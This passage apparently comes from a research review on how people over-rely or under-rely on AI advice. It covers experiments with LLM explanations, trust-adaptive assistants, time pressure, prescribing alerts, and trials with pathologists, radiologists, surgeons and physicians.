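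Chatbots commonly display a line saying that AI can make mistakes. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked such vague statements and preferred a direct request to double-check or verify the results. People may prefer such a request without acting on it, though. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no detectable effect on what people did.

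### When explanations expose errors and when they persuade

Explanations helped in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues because a wrong answer came with a path that visibly crossed a wall. A language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, and its mistakes are usually much harder to see.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such justifications with 308 people. Each answered eight obscure factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They saw a language model's answer with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The model was right half the time. The last row of the table estimates the results for a more accurate model if people still followed right and wrong advice at the same rates.

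| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Followed wrong advice | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Correct answers, model right half the time | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Correct answers if the model were right 80% of the time | 58% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed the model's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people guess wrong. Explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. With a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, explanations alone would do about as well as sources alone, even though explanations increase over-reliance.

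Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People followed 70 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent ones. Visible errors therefore reduced over-reliance, but people still followed most of the answers even when simple arithmetic could refute them. These users had to read a paragraph and compare two numbers to spot the error, whereas the maze users only had to notice a change of colour.

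Sources helped partly because they led people to spend more time. When the model was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised the average time per question from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Kim and colleagues also found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some participants said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible. A user too rushed to open the links might get only this reassurance.

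Other experiments also suggest that explanations mostly change how much people agree with an AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) combined explanations with separate advice for each type of input. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8 to 77.4 per cent, but over-reliance, the share of wrong advice they followed, also rose, from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent. The share of appropriate decisions still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent, because the AI was right about three times in four.

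*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, explanations did not change how confident people were in their own decisions, although the AI's stated certainty did.

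Experienced people can also respond to the wrong features. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI systems. After agreeing on a first answer, each team saw answers from two systems, with confidence scores and explanations. The best signs that an AI's answer was right were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question in its explanation, but teams tended to choose explanations with quotations and overlapping wording. Of the leading features, only the use of specific evidence from the question predicted both correct answers and the teams' choices. These are correlations, but they suggest that explanations should point to particular clues that a user can check at a glance.

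### An assistant that adapts to trust

If explanations push people towards the AI's answer, a system could show them only when a user is likely to reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

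Trust strongly predicted whether doctors followed the AI's advice. They followed 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. These figures cover only cases in which the doctor had first disagreed with the AI.

The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt it when trust was above 8. For example, it might recommend a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another possibility. Among both laypeople and doctors, supporting reasons reduced under-reliance when trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Final decisions also became more accurate, and the assistant worked best when it used both kinds of explanation.

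Showing explanations or counter-arguments on every case worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate overall. Laypeople with an overconfident AI did worse when their trust was high if they saw counter-arguments every time. The researchers suspect that people examine counter-arguments less closely when they see them on every case. The researchers tested the ten-second pause at times of high trust only with laypeople.

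They also tried the adaptive explanations with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the simulated AI. Among laypeople, over-reliance when trust was high was 42 per cent with the adaptive assistant and 56 per cent without it. Under-reliance when trust was low was 44 per cent with it and 65 per cent without it. Each group had only 30 people, but this is among the better results for any design because both kinds of error fell.

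The supporting explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait, so some of their benefit might have come from the delay. A larger obstacle is that the assistant depended on people rating their trust in it after every problem. When the researchers estimated trust from the record of each session instead, the estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (0.51 at best) and were poor at identifying moments of very high or low trust. Asking for a rating after every slide would add work that a busy pathologist might resent or rush through.

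The method also responds to the user's level of trust, regardless of whether the particular answer is doubtful. A user with high trust therefore sees counter-arguments to right answers as well as wrong ones. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be appropriate when the AI is much more accurate than the user. A system could show counter-arguments only when trust is high and the AI's confidence is low, but this would leave users unprotected when the AI is confidently wrong.

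### Confident errors

Even perfectly calibrated software makes some errors with high confidence. In the example of the 100 slides, 4 of the 12 errors have a score of 95 per cent, so a pathologist who checks only the 20 doubtful slides will miss them. If the software were overconfident, the pathologist would miss a larger share of its errors.

In the quiz tournament, when a team and its AI systems disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence score was little better than chance. On one question about the periodic table, one system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, and answered "carbon" with 93 per cent confidence. The other system gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87 per cent. Different people had built the systems, so their scores were not on a common scale.

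These teams, which knew the subject well and had already worked out an answer together, gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose above 10 per cent when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Gor and colleagues also found that when one system repeated the team's own mistake, the team failed to adopt a right answer from the other system 64.5 per cent of the time. A second AI is therefore a useful check only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first and from the user.

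A reliability score based on how closely an image resembles the AI's training images might catch some confident errors. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, which used such a score, an unusual lesion could have a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 and a reliability score of only 11. Every participant saw both scores, though, so the experiment could not test whether the reliability score helped.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest building deliberate errors into a system and pointing them out to users who miss them. If some of these errors had high confidence scores, users would learn that advice with a high score can still be wrong, and an employer would learn which users still check it. None of these experiments tested this. An employer who tried it would have to make sure that no planted error affected a real applicant or patient.

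## Experiments that add time pressure or extra tasks

In most of the online experiments described so far, people worked at their own pace on one task. In the simulator experiments, people were usually busy throughout, so the results can show whether a prompt or display helps a busy operator but not how much strain reduces its benefit. Researchers need to vary the strain while keeping the software the same to learn whether strain raises over-reliance. They also need to vary the design to learn whether it still works under strain, and few have varied both.

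### Interruptions and complexity in electronic prescribing

Lyell and colleagues tested whether interruptions and complex cases lead people to rely more on wrong alerts. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to enter prescriptions for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one medicine with a prescribing error that made it unsafe. A pharmacist rated one of these nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

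The prescribing software gave correct alerts for three patients, wrong alerts for three and no alerts for three. The wrong alerts flagged a safe medicine instead of the unsafe one, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a built-in drug reference.

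Each set of three patients included a simple case with three medicines and a complex case with eight medicines and nearly three times as much information. The remaining case was also simple, but the software interrupted students while they were reading the drug reference. They had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before they could continue.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
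|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine, simple case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Missed the unsafe medicine, interrupted case | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Missed the unsafe medicine, complex case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe medicine, simple case | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out a safe medicine, interrupted case | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Left out a safe medicine, complex case | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

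Wrong alerts increased both kinds of error. Across all cases, students missed the unsafe medicine 78 per cent of the time with wrong alerts and 49 per cent with none. They left out the safe medicine 64 per cent of the time when the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7 per cent with no alerts. Interruptions and complexity did not significantly change either kind of error when the alerts were wrong.

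This is weak evidence that interruptions are harmless on a hospital ward. The students had no time limit, and their half-finished orders were still on the screen when they returned. They also missed nearly four in five unsafe medicines in the simple cases, which left little room for the miss rate to rise.

Lyell and colleagues suspected that their complex cases weren't complex enough, because students without alerts missed about as many unsafe medicines in them as in the simple ones. But without alerts, students did leave out more safe medicines in complex cases, and they found these cases significantly more demanding. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Goddard and colleagues, harder cases reduced general practitioners' unaided accuracy but did not increase their commission errors.

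Complexity has done more harm in monitoring tasks. Lyell and colleagues cite an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people watched for readings outside the normal range. They did worse when they had to remember the limits for four kinds of raw numbers than when they could look at gauges with the danger zones marked.

### How closely the students checked

The software also recorded how students used the drug reference, and Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records for the uninterrupted cases in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. When students opened the reference, they spent 34 per cent of their time reading it if there were no alerts, 27 per cent if the alerts were wrong and 18 per cent if they were correct. Students who did not open the page that would have exposed a wrong alert were more likely to follow it.

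Complexity also reduced checking. Students spent 34 per cent of their time on the reference in simple cases and 20 per cent in complex ones. The median simple case took 2 minutes 45 seconds and the median complex case 5 minutes 25 seconds, so they read for about a minute in both. But complex cases involved eight medicines instead of three, which left about 8 seconds per medicine instead of 18.

Students opened the pages that mattered about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, which may explain why errors did not rise. However, 46 per cent of the students who opened the page that contradicted a false alert still followed the alert. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". A count of opened pages can therefore overstate how much real checking took place.

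### Why people who make errors may report a lighter load

In an analysis published in 2018, the same team found that students who missed the unsafe medicine, an omission error, reported a lighter cognitive load than those who caught it. For commission errors, there was no difference in load. If overload had caused these errors, the students who made them should have reported a heavier load.

A light load may be a sign that people weren't checking the advice, so this result doesn't mean that a heavier load protects them from errors. To find out whether load causes over-reliance, researchers have to impose it themselves, and this experiment included no time limit or competing task.

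Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, linked automation bias to cognitive load. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in healthcare, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. They found automation bias even in single tasks, typically when people had to make a diagnosis and the automation's answer was hard to verify. Many human factors researchers had thought it occurred only when people had several tasks.

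The findings of the review and the prescribing experiment are compatible. Checking a prescription may be hard enough to produce automation bias even with only three medicines, so adding five more would make little difference. But the review compared tasks from different studies, which also differed in many other ways, and few of those studies tested whether people made significantly more errors with automation than without it. The review is better evidence that the effort needed to check advice matters than that a given person over-relies on it more when busy.

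### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. To add time pressure, the software showed a ten-second countdown for half the images and limited what the experts could do once it ended.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without AI was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it.

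The frequency of overturned judgments did not rise under time pressure, but with only 280 estimates in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed an increase from 7 to 10 per cent. The 7 per cent figure includes only overturned judgments, so it is not an over-reliance rate.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, examines another risk, false confirmation, in which wrong AI output reinforces an expert's own mistake. A count of overturned correct judgments leaves out these cases because the expert was already wrong.

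When the AI did mislead the experts, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test this difference statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied by about 20 points from case to case, the difference could easily be due to chance.

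There is better evidence that the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight when rushed. Their average weight of advice, calculated with absolute distances, rose significantly from 0.48 to 0.54. This is also called stronger anchoring, meaning that a number has more pull on a person's own estimate. In a separate model of the final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

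These weights cover right and wrong advice together, and giving the AI more weight may have been sensible. The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they had the AI. They were more accurate with the AI and a ten-second countdown than alone without one. On the 25 per cent threshold, however, the AI did slightly more harm than good, leading experts to abandon a right judgment in 38 cases and correct a wrong one in 29.

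Experts who were more experienced, or who had been more confident in their estimates when working alone, gave the AI less weight. Those who felt confident when using the AI gave it more weight, so confidence during AI-assisted work is a poor sign that someone has checked the AI's advice.

The countdown may have been a mild strain, because pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that in practice the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist who can handle a ten-second limit on ten images may still check less carefully after several hours of work.

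### Whether hurried people rely more on automation

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. Depending on it improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

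Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people followed the aid more and matched or exceeded its performance. Time pressure can therefore reduce under-reliance as well as increase over-reliance, and the net effect depends on how often the aid is wrong.

Using automation more is also different from accepting its mistakes. In a missile-planning experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, participants used the automation more often under time pressure, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

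Rosbach and colleagues cite other mixed results. Rastogi and colleagues found that people predicting students' performance with AI were less able to move away from its predictions when time was short. A study of consumers' price judgments found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

They also cite luggage-screening experiments from Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is short. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and others had a less reliable one. The aid gave its advice before the participant inspected the image in one experiment and afterwards in the other.

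When the advice came first, time pressure hurt the performance of participants with and without an aid. When it came after their own inspection, time pressure hurt only those without an aid. Rieger and Manzey therefore recommend giving advice after the person's own assessment. However, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, and more time pressure never improved overall performance.

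The order of advice differed between two separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain part of the result. The result also concerns decision quality, which may not fall when people follow more incorrect advice if they also follow more correct advice.

### Answering first with a timer running

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared answer-first and advice-first designs with and without time pressure. Two of the researchers also worked on the meal experiment.

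Participants acted as doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and a set of rules, such as one that a certain combination of symptoms calls for vitamins. Some rules led to an intermediate symptom that participants then had to use in another rule. Two medicines were acceptable for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 point for choosing the better medicine, 0.5 for the other acceptable one and 0 for any other choice.

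The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, for an average score of 0.70. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, which was easy to check. Participants had no AI, saw its advice before answering, answered before seeing its advice, or had a mixed design that randomly used one of these three for each alien.

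Under time pressure, participants saw two timers. One showed the time left in the session, and the other counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers, but participants could still answer. In the answer-first design, once participants gave their first answer, this timer reset to 20 seconds, the recommended time for considering the AI's advice.

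Swaroop and colleagues counted participants as over-relying whenever they gave the AI's answer and that answer was not the best one. The over-reliance rates therefore include cases where participants accepted a second-best medicine, which is a milder failure than accepting a wrong one.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timers shown in every other block. Under time pressure, over-reliance was 56 per cent with advice first and 42 per cent with answer first. Average scores were similar, at 0.72 and 0.75, but the answer-first design took 56 seconds per alien, compared with 39 for advice-first. Without timers, over-reliance was 51 and 37 per cent, so the gap between the designs was 14 percentage points in both conditions.

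When the advice came first, the increase from 51 to 56 per cent was not statistically significant. However, people who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, which made the blocks without timers a flawed comparison. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them.

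| | Score, calm | Seconds, calm | Over-reliance, calm | Score, timed | Seconds, timed | Over-reliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

This time, time pressure significantly increased over-reliance, by 18 percentage points, when the advice came first. This is some of the clearest evidence that strain can raise over-reliance, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the timers and measured how often they accepted poor advice.

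Under time pressure, the over-reliance rate was 15 points lower with the answer-first design than with advice first, a significant difference. In calm conditions, it was 5 points lower, which was not significant. The larger difference under time pressure could be due to chance, because each AI design had only about 46 people in each condition, so these figures are weak evidence that answering first helps more under strain.

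Over-reliance with the answer-first design was still 8 percentage points higher with timers than without. A hospital that measured a rate of 36 per cent with this design in calm conditions might therefore find a higher rate on a busy day, even though the design still did better than the alternative.

### Why the researchers preferred advice first under pressure

Swaroop and colleagues judged that showing advice first was the better tradeoff under time pressure, even though its over-reliance rate was higher. It was 14 seconds faster per alien than having people answer before they saw the advice, and the average score was not significantly lower. Without time pressure, the two designs took about the same time.

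The scores were close partly because over-reliance could affect only the 40 per cent of cases in which the AI did not recommend the best medicine. A 15-percentage-point difference in over-reliance therefore comes to 6 cases in 100. If half of those involved a second-best medicine, correcting them all would raise the total score by 4.5 points per 100 cases. The actual difference was about 2 points. People who answered first may have made other mistakes or rejected more good advice, but no under-reliance rate was reported.

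The time saving was larger. At 41 seconds per alien, a participant who saw the advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn roughly 22 points. At 55 seconds per alien, a participant who answered first could treat about 22 and earn roughly 17 points.

This comparison assumes that treating more patients is worth some extra mistakes. The advice-first participant would also lose about 7.6 points to mistakes, compared with 5.2 for the answer-first participant. On these rough figures, answering first would be better if each lost point did more than about twice as much harm as each earned point did good. An emergency department with a full waiting room may prefer speed, while a pathology laboratory might do better to leave some slides until the next day.

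Whether advice should come first could also depend on the person and the case. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who over-relied on the AI more and those who over-relied less, and compared their results in the mixed design under time pressure. On hard cases, those who over-relied more scored 55 per cent when the advice came first and 70 per cent when they answered first. Those who over-relied less scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first.

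In this exploratory analysis, participants' over-reliance in the first half of a session predicted their over-reliance in the second half. Need for cognition and other personality traits did not significantly predict it. A system might therefore be able to identify the people who need help, and their earlier behavior may be more useful for this than a questionnaire.

Using an answer-first step on only some cases may increase over-reliance on AI advice in the others. Without time pressure, people in this mixed design over-relied on advice shown at the start more than people who always got their advice that way. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It did not appear under time pressure, perhaps because over-reliance was already high.

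These results all come from logic puzzles that supplied every fact a participant needed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking deliberately from the start because the puzzles were unfamiliar, which would reduce the benefit of a forcing function. The extra 14 seconds may also not apply to doctors, who can often reach a first answer quickly.

### Time to look and time to reconsider

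In an answer-first design, users can run short of time while forming their answer or while deciding whether to change it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied these two periods separately. The effect of having less time to study the case depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision, though they generally kept their first answer.

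Giving people little time to reconsider could make an answer-first design look better than it is. If a pathologist estimates 30 per cent, then sees an AI estimate of 60 per cent and has five seconds to respond, the easiest choice is to keep the 30. Over-reliance on the AI would fall, but under-reliance would rise.

Some of the benefit in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment might have arisen this way, since participants had a recommended 20 seconds to revise their answers. The experiment did not vary the two periods separately, so its results can't show how much. Participants' scores suggest that any increase in rejected good advice was too small to cancel the benefit, but the uncertainty in those scores is about as large as the difference between the designs.

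A designer could reduce this problem by giving users a quick way to compare the two answers, such as highlighting the cells that the software counted and the pathologist did not. That would make reconsidering easier while keeping the first answer. None of these experiments tested this combination.

### Explanations under time pressure

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, combined pressure with different explanations. They had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone get right only about 55 per cent of the time. Participants answered, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews.

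One group saw no explanation. Another saw the review with highlights on words that suggested it was genuine or fake. A third read an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could produce a justification for either answer.

Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. In the baseline condition, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under time pressure, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if the participant gave it within 30 seconds.

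Time pressure had the strongest effect. Under time pressure, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations were significantly less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and significantly less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both measures also fell in the group that saw highlighted words, which suggests that people became worse at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical or more trusting.

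The group with ChatGPT's explanations still had the highest accuracy overall. A designer who compared only average accuracy would therefore choose these explanations and miss that they were less useful when people were rushed.

Raising the stakes did not reliably help. When people could lose money, those given no explanation were 6 per cent less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice, and those given ChatGPT's explanations were 8 per cent less likely. People spent about 30 seconds per review whether or not a wrong answer cost them money, although Haduong and Smith had expected them to slow down and think more carefully under pressure. But in the hard mazes, a larger reward for correct answers had reduced over-reliance. People can solve a maze with effort, but effort may do little for someone who has no good way to recognise a fake review.

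These experiments on different designs all used time limits. None gave participants a second task to do at the same time or tested them when they were tired, so they offer little guidance on which design would help a pathologist who is taking phone calls or nearing the end of a shift.

Time limits can also make people work faster than they need to. Under time pressure, Haduong and Smith's participants had 30 seconds per review but used only about 20, and the researchers attribute their worse decisions to rushing. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people kept working quickly after the timers were removed. Displaying a countdown beside each case may therefore reduce employees' checking more than the deadline requires, and their checking may not recover immediately when the countdown is switched off.

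## Trials with physicians

Physicians have professional knowledge that most people in the online experiments lacked. An experienced radiologist may see at once that an AI suggestion is wrong. If such knowledge were enough to catch wrong advice, hospitals would have little need for designs that prevent over-reliance. Researchers have tested whether it is enough by giving doctors wrong advice on cases with known answers.

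### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system, which suggested a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

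| Radiologists' experience | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still on fewer than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

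These accuracy figures don't translate directly into over-reliance rates, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's category may have chosen another wrong one. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest, although difficulty alone probably doesn't explain a fall of 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists. The researchers varied the suggestions but not the reading conditions, so the experiment does not test time pressure, fatigue or competing tasks.

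An AI can also mislead radiologists by missing a cancer. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which fits the attentional account of omission errors. Explanations are of limited use in such cases, because the software has made no suggestion to explain.

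Other evidence suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. In experiments that DHInsights described, the researcher Viñas found that doctors seemed no better at noticing an AI's classification errors than laypeople in an earlier study. The doctors also failed to notice that a treatment did nothing, despite evidence that their patients had not healed.

### Physicians trained to evaluate AI

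Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group at Lahore University of Management Sciences has run two randomised trials with physicians trained to use language models. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

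Three physicians who did not know the participants' group assignments scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent of cases with flawed ones.

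These averages understate the effect of each error, because half the recommendations in the flawed group were still correct. If scores on the vignettes with correct recommendations did not change, physicians lost about 28 points on each vignette with a planted error. The 20-hour course evidently did not prevent this, though without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the course helped.

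The comparison group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference may include physicians who would have missed the diagnosis on their own as well as those the AI misled.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI suggested diagnoses during simulated consultations, but only some physicians could see them. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 per cent) for physicians who could not see it. At the latter rate, about 21 of the 29 errors would have happened without the display. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), but the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect.

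Physicians in those consultations had to deal with a simulated patient while suggestions appeared, which is closer to normal practice than reading a vignette. Because both groups had this extra work, the comparison does not show whether it increased over-reliance. Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette. The registration for Qazi's trial, as reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial gave both groups the same time limit and tested neither factor.

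### Surgeons and incision overlays

*The surgeon in the loop* (STITCHES, 2026), an article in a surgical newsletter, describes an experiment in which 19 surgeons accepted or rejected AI suggestions for where to cut, drawn on the image of a robotic operation. They accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 61 per cent, and rejected 23 per cent of the right ones, which is the under-reliance rate.

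The surgeons made the right choice about an overlay 65.4 per cent of the time. About three overlays in ten appear to have been wrong, so a surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than these surgeons were. Accepting every overlay could still be the worse policy, because a wrong incision may injure an organ, whereas a surgeon who rejects a correct overlay may choose an equally good line.

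A different kind of overlay gave better results. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, tested software that marks the pancreas and three nearby blood vessels during surgery for stomach cancer but leaves the surgeon to decide where to cut. Twenty surgeons watched four scenes of 10 to 15 seconds and drew an incision line on a still image, first without the overlay and then with it. Three experts rated the lines without knowing which had been drawn with the overlay. The odds of an unsafe line were a quarter as high with the overlay as without it.

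The surgeons always worked without the overlay first, so part of this improvement may have come from seeing each case a second time. Most had also led few of these operations, with a median of three. They benefited even though the software's outlines of the blood vessels were rough. The result fits Sarter's suggestion that information causes less over-reliance than a command, but Ishibayashi and colleagues did not test this with deliberately wrong overlays.

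The surgeons in that experiment watched a short clip once, which limited their time somewhat, but they had no patient to keep safe and no instruments to control. The main results of the two experiments compare correct overlays with wrong ones, or overlays with none, so they do not show whether surgeons rely on overlays more when tired or rushed.

### Doctors who reject good advice

Other studies have found the opposite problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, though extra information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. If both come from the same image, a misleading shadow may cause both to be wrong, so their agreement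 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians with access evidently failed to use much of the help available from it.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall but followed right advice more than wrong advice. The dermatologists were judging images within their own specialty, so they may have found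 the advice easier to check.

A design that made all these professionals more sceptical would help some but harm others, such as radiologists who already give the AI's good predictions too little weight. They need help recognising when the AI is right.

### An accuracy statement and a traffic light

Qazi's group tried to provide such help in its second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The group randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with a "nudge". The physicians evaluated six vignettes and could consult the recommendations as they wished. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

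The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and marked each recommendation with a numerical score and a red, orange or green light.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, green if the average is 100 per cent, and orange in between. In the invented examples below, ChatGPT's test accuracy is 90 per cent.

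| Confidence ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 40 and 30 | 55 | Red |
| 100, 100 and 75 | 91.7 | Orange |
| 97, 96 and 95 | 96 | Orange |
| 100, 100 and 100 | 100 | Green |

Averaging can hide one model's low confidence rating when the other two are very high, as in the second row. If two models give ratings of 100, the third rating has to fall below 70 before the light turns red. Orange can therefore mean either that all three ratings are high or that one is much lower than the others. Showing the lowest rating beside the average would let the physician distinguish these cases.

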